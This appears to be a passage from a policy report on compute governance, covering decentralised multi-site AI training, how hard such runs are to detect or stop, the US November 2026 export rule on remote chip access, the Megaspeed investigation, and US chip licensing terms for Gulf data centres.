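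Palanciyan and colleagues describe the benefit as "operational rather than competitive". A university with small allocations on three machines can combine them into one run, but a developer with access to one large cluster would do better to use that. Public machines can also be used to train much larger models than theirs. In *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, Simpson (2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European infrastructure, though this is different from dividing a model among several institutions.

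The three-site experiment also produced a log that a regulator would find useful. A central coordinator assigned blocks of training data to each site and recorded which ones the site finished. Of 2,045 completed blocks, Frontier processed 1,181, LUMI 649 and Snellius 215. Anyone with this log and the model's size could calculate the total compute and each site's share. Public institutions could require such a log as a condition of using their machines together.

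### Open networks

Several start-ups train models on chips that outside contributors connect over the internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, had 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. At its peak, the training run used 14 machines with a total of 112 H100s. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging results, so the chips were training 82 percent of the time. Prime Intellect approved the contributors in advance.

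Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, a larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that at least 70 contributors took part, with an average of about 17 in each round. The system compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of more than 146, so the chips waited only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, a utilisation of 94.5 percent. A validator tested whether contributions improved the model, chose which ones to include and rewarded the contributors through a blockchain.

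Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are high-end data centre chips. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the network's model scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 scored 84.3 percent. Llama 2 had almost twice as much training data, but it came out in 2023, so the network had roughly matched a model almost three years old.

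The table compares these runs with Grok 4, using Epoch AI's figures or the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI and Snellius | 0.6 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 36 million times more |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times more |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times more |
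| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times more |

Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI found that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap to the largest runs of late 2026 is probably wider than the table shows. Covenant-72B's training compute was also only about one-twentieth of the EU's threshold.

Open networks have been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than the frontier. If both trends continued, open networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will this decade, because they would have to attract enormous numbers of chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins at a peak of 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, as much as it took to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that the comparison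 is loose, since protein simulation and AI training use chips very differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether the internet is fast enough. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, told Transformer (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*) that frontier training on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, but that several small data centres might manage it. Epoch AI is more optimistic about bandwidth and thinks the shortage of chips will matter more. The results from Covenant-72B favour Epoch AI's view, although its contributors' hardware was closer to Erdil's small data centres than to ordinary computers.

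INTELLECT-2 was easier to spread out because it used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the better ones. More than 800 machines took part. Most of them only generated attempts and sent back text, which is far smaller than a gradient. These machines used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Generating attempts looks like inference to a cloud provider because it has no backward pass. A national cloud could therefore contribute a large share of a model's training while its monitoring correctly showed only inference.

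### What providers and governments can see

Kryś and colleagues argue that these methods make it easier to split a training run among providers. A provider could look for clusters that regularly exchange large amounts of data with the same outside addresses, but that pattern is harder to recognise when the exchanges are infrequent or compressed. Each site training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would send about 1.6 terabytes per exchange without compression, but about 11 gigabytes with Covenant-72B's method, which is unremarkable for a large data centre.

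Ansari notes that workload classification also becomes less accurate when a job is spread over several providers. The drop in accuracy should be limited for ordinary training, because each site still performs thousands of complete training steps on its own.

The chips, money and people are harder to disperse. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their compute but not how much they need. The four-cloud run would therefore still leave records of chip sales and invoices, and its engineers would know about it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to argue that sites too small to be registered could together pass legal thresholds, but at a cost that rises sharply near the frontier.

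Sales records and invoices help only a government that can obtain them. If the developer is in a fifth country, the complete set of invoices is there.

### Stopping a run at several sites

In ordinary data-parallel training, every site has to take part in every step. If one country shut down its site, the whole run would stop until the developer reorganised it, so each host would have a temporary veto. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that veto because the other sites keep training.

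Suppose one of the four governments ordered its cloud to stop halfway through the 90-day run. The other three clouds could finish the second half in 60 days instead of 45, so training would end on day 105. If two governments did this, it would end on day 135. The developer might also replace the lost capacity. Douillard, Rush and colleagues temporarily increased the number of learners from 4 to 16 during a run, which shortened training by 38 percent without making the model noticeably worse.

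Intervening at the synchroniser may not stop a training run, even though every site depends on it to combine their work. It runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could put it in a country with no AI data centres and no rules about them. Shutting it down might not end the run, because each site has a full copy of the model and can continue alone. In the experiment on three supercomputers, Snellius kept training after LUMI and Frontier had dropped out.

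Public institutions have a practical advantage if they want to withdraw, because they usually grant time on their machines in short jobs. One plan by Palanciyan and colleagues limits jobs to eight hours. An institution could decline to start the next job without needing a court order or a technical means of interrupting a customer.

Open networks could eventually be harder to stop than any of these. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer design in which contributors coordinate directly and replace any machine that leaves, so a government would have no operator to give orders to. They found no training system that had fully achieved this by mid-2025. Covenant-72B did not achieve it either, because its contributors exchanged results through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and relied on the validator to select which results to use. A government could have disrupted the run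 by acting against Cloudflare or the validator, at least until the organisers found a substitute.

Proponents of decentralised training know about this "no-off problem" but weigh it differently. *Position Paper*, a 2024 essay on the risks of decentralised frontier models, argues that spreading control among many independent owners reduces risk overall. One argument for that view is that decentralisation prevents a few companies from controlling the most capable systems. However, decentralisation does not help a government that has found a dangerous model in training and needs to stop it quickly.

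Stopping the training would also leave copies of the unfinished model at every site, and a deletion order in one country would not apply to the copies in others. Whoever held a copy would still need chips to use it. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users takes specialised clusters that most people cannot afford, and a government can shut down the clusters on its own territory.

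## The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

A government may have some authority over the chips in a foreign data centre even if it has none over the data centre itself. The United States has claimed such authority over rented chips since 19 November 2026, when an export rule took effect. A supplier needs an American licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a lot of compute to companies from China or any of about twenty other countries. The rule matters for sovereign clouds because it depends on which chips a cloud uses, regardless of who owns it.

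### Why renting did not count as exporting

The main American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. They apply to the buyer as well as the destination, so a supplier needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to Malaysia.

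The same company could rent chips in Malaysia without a licence. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to an official opinion of January 2009. The bureau advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. It also took the view that no export occurred if a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it.

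This distinction became valuable once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls rented cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the controls. Egan and Heim had thought renting was safer than selling, since a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. But a provider will do so only if it knows who the customer is and has a reason to turn the business away.

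### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a company registered in Singapore, rents out computing power for AI. It was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and rapidly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises New York Times reporting, dates the split from 7Road to 2023 and reports that Megaspeed soon bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, places Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

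Officials suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, which would have broken export law. Bloomberg reported a gap between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the capacity it declared, although Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. Officials also suspect Megaspeed of renting chips to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The old opinions generally allowed such rentals. Neither suspicion has been proved, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

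The American investigation began in 2024. In May 2025, officials asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments' statement of 16 November 2026 mentions no charges against the company.

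Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that this inquiry concerned Singaporean law and that no other country had asked for it. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), police found too little evidence to establish that the former chief executive had committed offences over the purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Inquiries into the company and six other people continue.

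Singapore's police also needed information from the United States. Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that Singapore asked about Supermicro, an American server maker, in 2025 and had received limited help. Singapore could question the company but lacked records from the United States, where investigators could demand Nvidia's sales records. Those investigators worked with Singapore's police to inspect the company. A federation of national clouds would have the same difficulty in more countries at once.

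### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration had planned a much larger system. On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with terms that depended on a country's tier. It also placed export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

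The American chip industry's trade association complained that officials had finished the rule in the administration's last days without formally consulting companies (SIA 2025). It called the rule "poorly calibrated" and rejected the government's assurance that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it, but until then companies could not be sure which parts were still valid.

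On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or a cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate's version is S. 3519. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advised cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users, and to verify customers and document individual transactions more carefully.

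The November rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it concerns overseas data centres. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a chip in Virginia without a licence under this rule, because the chip has not been exported. The bill is meant to cover such cases by bringing some foreign use of chips in the United States under export law.

### What the rule requires

The new licence requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" that its chips will give a listed customer direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as it did in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft on customer identification. A listed customer is a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. The Bureau of Industry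 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications, so the rule does not ban such access outright.

If a data centre starts supplying a listed customer on a large scale after the chips have arrived, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

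Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. This is in effect a know-your-customer rule for anyone renting out chips in large numbers, and it will probably be as unreliable as other ownership checks. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in a third country, and the record in banking suggests that few governments could find out who really owned it.

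The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. The bureau considers them less dangerous than other AI. But they also need training, and they run on the same chips as language models. A data centre relying on the exemption would have to know that a customer was training a recommender and not a chatbot. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, tested can separate training from other work, but the exemption depends on what kind of model is being trained. The data centre would probably have to rely on the customer's description and the terms of the contract.

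The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports.

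This exemption gives American hyperscalers an advantage over sovereign clouds. AWS can send chips to its own region in Malaysia and have the shipments reported, while a Malaysian company building a national cloud has to wait for a licence. The bureau could use that licence to impose conditions, as it has in individually negotiated agreements elsewhere. The exemption does not apply to the separate rule on customers, so AWS would still need a licence to supply a Chinese company on a large scale.

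The bureau also tightened checks on factories that make and package advanced chips for designers in countries subject to the licence requirements. This is meant to stop those designers from having equivalent chips made in a third country.

### The 12 million TPP line

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same.

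Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can supply a listed customer with at most 757 H100s without a licence. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the 12 million threshold.

For 16-bit training, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent of this speed, the customer gets 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second and needs about 33 million seconds, or 386 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time. The table shows how long a 12-million-TPP cluster would take to train some of the models and reach some of the thresholds in earlier examples with 16-bit numbers.

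| Training run or threshold | Compute | Time at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 19 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 386 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

The line is therefore far too low to separate frontier training from mid-sized training, fine-tuning and large inference services. This may be intentional, since the bureau says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models. The $2 billion that Megaspeed reportedly spent on chips would have bought about 67,000 at $30,000 each, or 88 times the number at the line.

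TPP measures capacity, whereas the thresholds in the EU, California and New York measure the total operations used in training. Capacity is much easier for a cloud provider to check, because it only has to count the chips in the order, without estimating utilisation, separating failed experiments from the final run, or waiting to see how long the job lasts. But a customer could run 757 chips continuously for years without reaching the rule's threshold.

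A low threshold also makes it less attractive to split a training run across clouds. A Chinese developer staying just below the threshold at each cloud would need 43 separate clouds to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, even if training across them were perfectly efficient. It would have to negotiate a contract with each cloud, and every site would need enough tightly connected chips to hold a full copy of the model. Smaller runs are easier to split, since four clouds supplying 757 H100s each would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 97 days.

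### Linked data centres

The rule tries to prevent this by adding up the compute at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them pool resources, share jobs and copy data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked. The law firm advises companies with several sites to work out whether the clause applies to them, but says little about what separate companies should do.

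Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s from each of the four companies in the earlier federation. Each supplies 7.9 million TPP, below the line, but together they supply 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the limit. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on how closely the four clouds work together:

| Arrangement | Would the clause add up the compute? |
|---|---|
| One company runs all four sites as a single cloud | Almost certainly |
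| Four companies share a catalogue and accept one another's logins | Probably not, if jobs and data stay with each member |
| Four companies let a broker move jobs and copy data among them | Probably, since the description does not depend on common ownership |
| Four unconnected clouds host a run that the customer coordinates | Unclear, because only the customer has linked them |

The last arrangement is the most troublesome. The four sites use a method such as DiLoCo to exchange updates and build one model, so they might seem to be operating as one system, but the clouds' owners have not pooled anything. Each owner sees 500 busy chips and occasional traffic to outside addresses, and may not know that the other three sites exist. Even if a court considered the sites linked, the government would still have to show that an individual supplier knew enough to need a licence.

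Ignorance is a weaker defence in a federation with a broker, because members that share a scheduling system could easily find out how many chips a customer has across the group. Officials could treat a failure to check as deliberate avoidance. To comply, each member would only have to report a customer identifier and a number of chips, which reveals far less than usage records or workload details.

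However, the clause may encourage federations that want Chinese customers to keep their scheduling and records separate, because the more closely their systems work together, the more likely they are to count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves listed customers from the rest. That makes sense for one company, but in a federation it could remove the shared view of a customer's compute that identity checks and thresholds depend on.

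The rule is also vague about whose use counts towards the threshold. In one place the bureau refers to compute for "companies" from the listed countries, and in another to compute for "an entity". If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers, it exceeds the threshold if their use is counted together, but is far below it if each customer is counted separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way compute is added up to be important subjects in the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

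### How American law follows a chip abroad

American export rules apply to American-made products wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some products made abroad with American technology, so the United States can control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its use or user within a foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". Either can require an American licence.

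Suppose a French cloud provider buys 5,000 H100s for French customers. Two years later, it rents 1,000 of them, totalling 15.8 million TPP, to a company whose parent is in Shanghai. Under the new rule, the provider needs an American licence, although no chip has moved and no American company has taken part. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies even if the provider was not a party to the original export.

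American export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The November rule removes this *de minimis* exemption when someone in the supply chain knows about a prohibited use. In that case, a European manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into its own servers.

The main attraction of this approach for compute governance is its reach. The 2024 draft on customer identification would not have covered OVHcloud's own machines, but the November rule, without a treaty or a European law, covers the American chips in them if OVHcloud serves a large enough Chinese customer.

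The legal basis may still face a challenge. The bureau spent years telling companies that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and many invested and signed contracts on that understanding. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these existing services "contestable". The threat of "future export restrictions" after the 90-day deadline suggests that Washington expects to rely at least as much on withholding new chips as on punishing past conduct.

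### Where that reach stops

Withholding chips has little effect on a cloud that does not need more. Other clouds might eventually be able to buy chips from a company outside American influence, such as Huawei. For now, though, Huawei produces much less AI compute than Nvidia, so most sovereign clouds will need American suppliers for their next upgrade. This gives them a reason to obey a rule that their own government has not adopted.

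The US government also has to detect violations. Inspectors can notice when smuggled chips are missing from a warehouse or data centre, but rented chips stay where their paperwork says they are, so an inspection or location check would not reveal a violation. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and records of who owns the customer, most of which are in the host country.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from a small outlet, questioned whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule. The Megaspeed case gives this some support, since an inquiry into one company has already taken two years and involved two governments. The Commerce and Justice departments point to charges against 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump. Those charges are a real deterrent, but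 their number is small compared with the estimated hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into China and the 117 data centre projects approved in Malaysia alone.

Foreign governments could supply the missing inspectors, but they are not obliged to. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account and will not tolerate fraud or dishonesty to evade them. A company that lied on a customs form could therefore be prosecuted in Singapore, but one that rented chips to a Chinese customer without an American licence might not have broken Singaporean law if it deceived no one.

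Malaysia had a similar gap in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, although the trade ministry offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade. The ministry added that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it could lose a lot by either defying the rule or enforcing it strictly. On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government had also asked Washington for clarification, begun looking into alleged re-exports, and planned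 to notify the 117 approved projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements.

Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who had bought the chips. He asked the United States to name the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Washington could easily provide much of this information, because it can demand sales records from Nvidia, as it did for Megaspeed. A list of importers would not identify the companies renting the chips, but Malaysian officials could use it to find out which data centres to ask.

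Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Much of the disagreement therefore remains, because the licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia largely exempts American companies and falls mainly on the investors Anwar wants to protect.

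The United States has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in its export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. These threats may persuade countries that depend on American chips and customers to cooperate. They may also strengthen the case for building sovereign clouds with other suppliers' chips, since governments may fear losing American ones over a customer's nationality.

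### The dispute over the rule

The case for the rule is that a chip gives a Chinese developer the same computing power whether the chip is in Shanghai or Singapore. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) If the shipment controls are worthwhile, it is hard to defend an exception for customers who use the chips over a network.

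Critics of the controls dispute that premise. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill on exporting AI systems would probably slow foreign adversaries' military and AI development. But it argues that the bills would also hold back innovation in the United States, and asks lawmakers to weigh the two effects. The November rule is milder than the blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers that Egan and Heim opposed, but a Chinese company unsure of getting a licence may still buy from Huawei.

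American policy is also not entirely consistent. Since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China on a case-by-case basis, subject to identity checks on remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks these sales create ambiguity and give China more high-end chips for frontier models than it would otherwise have. If Washington approves many sales to China while refusing licences for rentals elsewhere, Chinese developers will get compute that American suppliers cannot switch off instead of rented compute that a cloud provider could switch off.

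The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), it issued the 132-page text as an interim final rule, which took effect without the usual advance notice and public comment. The bureau also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

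That matters because the rule is unclear, and the bureau is the agency that handles export licences and has the technical staff. Companies are left unsure how to add up customers, when separate data centres count as linked, and how to prove that a workload is a recommender system. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to work out cautious answers, but a small national cloud may find it simpler to refuse every Chinese customer, or to serve them all in units of 757 chips.

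## Gulf data centres under American licence terms

In the Gulf, the United States has negotiated conditions directly with the governments and companies that want its chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large AI data centres but depend on American hardware. Their agreements are the best test so far of whether a country that supplies chips can get customer checks and monitoring adopted in a cloud that another state owns.

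### What the governments agreed

The two main buyers are G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

G42 made its first concessions before it had any of the chips it wanted. In 2023, it reached an understanding with the Bureau of Industry and Security that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). It also removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, according to The Next Web.

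In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised "robust US security standards" without describing them. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the first data centre, Stargate UAE. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the campus as built and operated with G42 and American companies, but does not specify which of them does what.

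A plan that officials were discussing in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American operators, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The first approvals, in October, went only to American companies such as Oracle. G42 cited its security measures to argue for its own licences, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

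G42 and Humain each won approval in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Even if a GB300 were only as fast as the older B200, 35,000 of them would total 1.26 billion TPP, 105 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. At 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit training, the chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days and 10^26 in about five weeks. The licence conditions therefore cover enough compute for a frontier-scale training run.

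Almheiri's *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026) reports that the first advanced chips reached the UAE in May 2026 and predicts that the campus's first 500 megawatts will start operating by the end of the year. Officials have published less about Saudi deliveries. In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 for an American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain did not name the customer, so outsiders cannot tell who will use most of the new capacity.

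### From licences to an approved list

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) changed the UAE's terms on 10 July 2026. It lets approved organisations receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, provided the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

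G42 and Core42 lose this status on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends it. If they have not become American companies by then, they have to apply again. Approval for government agencies, including the armed forces, has no expiry date but does not cover state-owned companies. The state therefore has more secure access to American chips than its main AI company does.

It is unclear whether the security and reporting requirements of November 2025 still apply. They were conditions of a licence, and the July rule removes the need for a licence without repeating them. They may still cover chips shipped earlier, or continue under the agreement between the two governments, but neither government has published enough to settle this. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise clients of the law firm Skadden that exporters must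 still check for restricted parties and prohibited uses and keep records. These duties are much narrower than continuous oversight of a data centre.

The rule also does not mention cloud customers. Because the bureau long held that renting out computing power was not an export, a company that rents chips from G42 may not count as an "end user". However, approval does not override licence requirements based on who will use a chip or for what purpose. The November 2026 rule on remote access appears to impose such a requirement, so G42 would probably need a licence to supply a Chinese company above the 12 million TPP threshold. The unpublished terms may bar smaller Chinese customers as well.

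### What is public about the controls

The best official evidence of the terms comes from Qatar. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips for the country through 2028: 100,000 for QAI, its national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the security requirements resemble those in earlier deals in the region and cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

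G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Its controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures, according to G42. In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador promised regular audits, outside validation and active oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Neither government has published the detailed terms:

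| Control | What officials or companies have described | What is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Know-your-customer checks, and access for authorised users only | Which customers are barred, and how far the provider must trace their owners |
| Physical security | Access controls and staff screening | The detailed standards, and whether American inspectors can arrive unannounced |
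| Separation of tenants | "Segregation mechanisms" at G42 | Whether these separate customers from one another, or only American chips from other equipment |
| Audits | Regular audits and outside validation | The auditors, the frequency and the results |
| Reports | A duty to report, with monitoring by the bureau | What the reports contain, when they are due and who else receives them |

G42 also plans a "Common Operating Picture", which would show where its American chips are, who controls them and who is using them. It would combine location checks with cryptographic records of the chips' use. Accounts of its progress differ. G42 said only that it intended to build the system. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said in spring 2026 that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, but called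 the wider Regulated Technology Environment "already operational". The UAE Embassy calls the system a pilot, while Almheiri, the embassy's commercial attaché, wrote in July as if it were already working. It is probably safest to call it a pilot.

It is also unclear who receives this information. The embassy refers to "US partners", which could mean officials or companies such as Microsoft. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, has said the system could give policymakers "total transparency", but also called it "a voluntary framework". If it is voluntary, G42 could presumably stop providing the data without breaking a licence condition, although that would hurt its next application.

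The system could be useful for compute thresholds if it records every token, as the embassy describes. An official with a reliable token count and the size of the model could estimate the compute used for a training run in Abu Dhabi by the same method developers use. But G42 has not published a technical design, and has presented the system as a way to prevent unauthorised use, not to measure training. Customers who chose confidential computing might also object to records this detailed.

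The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) raised the idea of publishing the security and reporting requirements. The governments have good reason to keep guard schedules and network designs secret, but that reason does not extend to which categories of customers are barred or how often audits take place. Outsiders need to know both to judge whether the terms are strict.

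### Leverage before delivery

G42's history is good evidence that a chip supplier can change how a foreign cloud company behaves. To get the chips, G42 cut ties with China, removed equipment and accepted American security rules. According to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg, G42's leaders have even had early discussions about letting American companies buy more than half of the group, so that it would keep its access after April 2027.

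Washington will keep much of this leverage while the campus is growing. The first 500 megawatts are only a tenth of the planned total, so most of the chips have yet to arrive. The buyers also have few alternatives. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's projects as a huge bet on Nvidia. Switching to AMD or Cerebras would make the buyers less dependent on Nvidia, but those companies' chips are also subject to American export law.

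Licensing could also solve part of the problem of federated clouds. Suppose a developer rented chips from G42, Humain and QAI. None of the three would know the developer's total usage, but the Bureau of Industry and Security could add it up if each had to report customers' identities and usage. The American government would then be the central body that most proposals for sharing records lack. The existing deals include reporting and identity checks, but the public doesn't know whether companies have to report each customer's usage.

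### Leverage after delivery

Once chips are installed, the United States can refuse new ones, withhold support or penalise the company, but it cannot easily take back the old ones. G42 could keep using them after its special status expired. The UAE controls the site, so American officials would need its cooperation to seize equipment or shut off the power.

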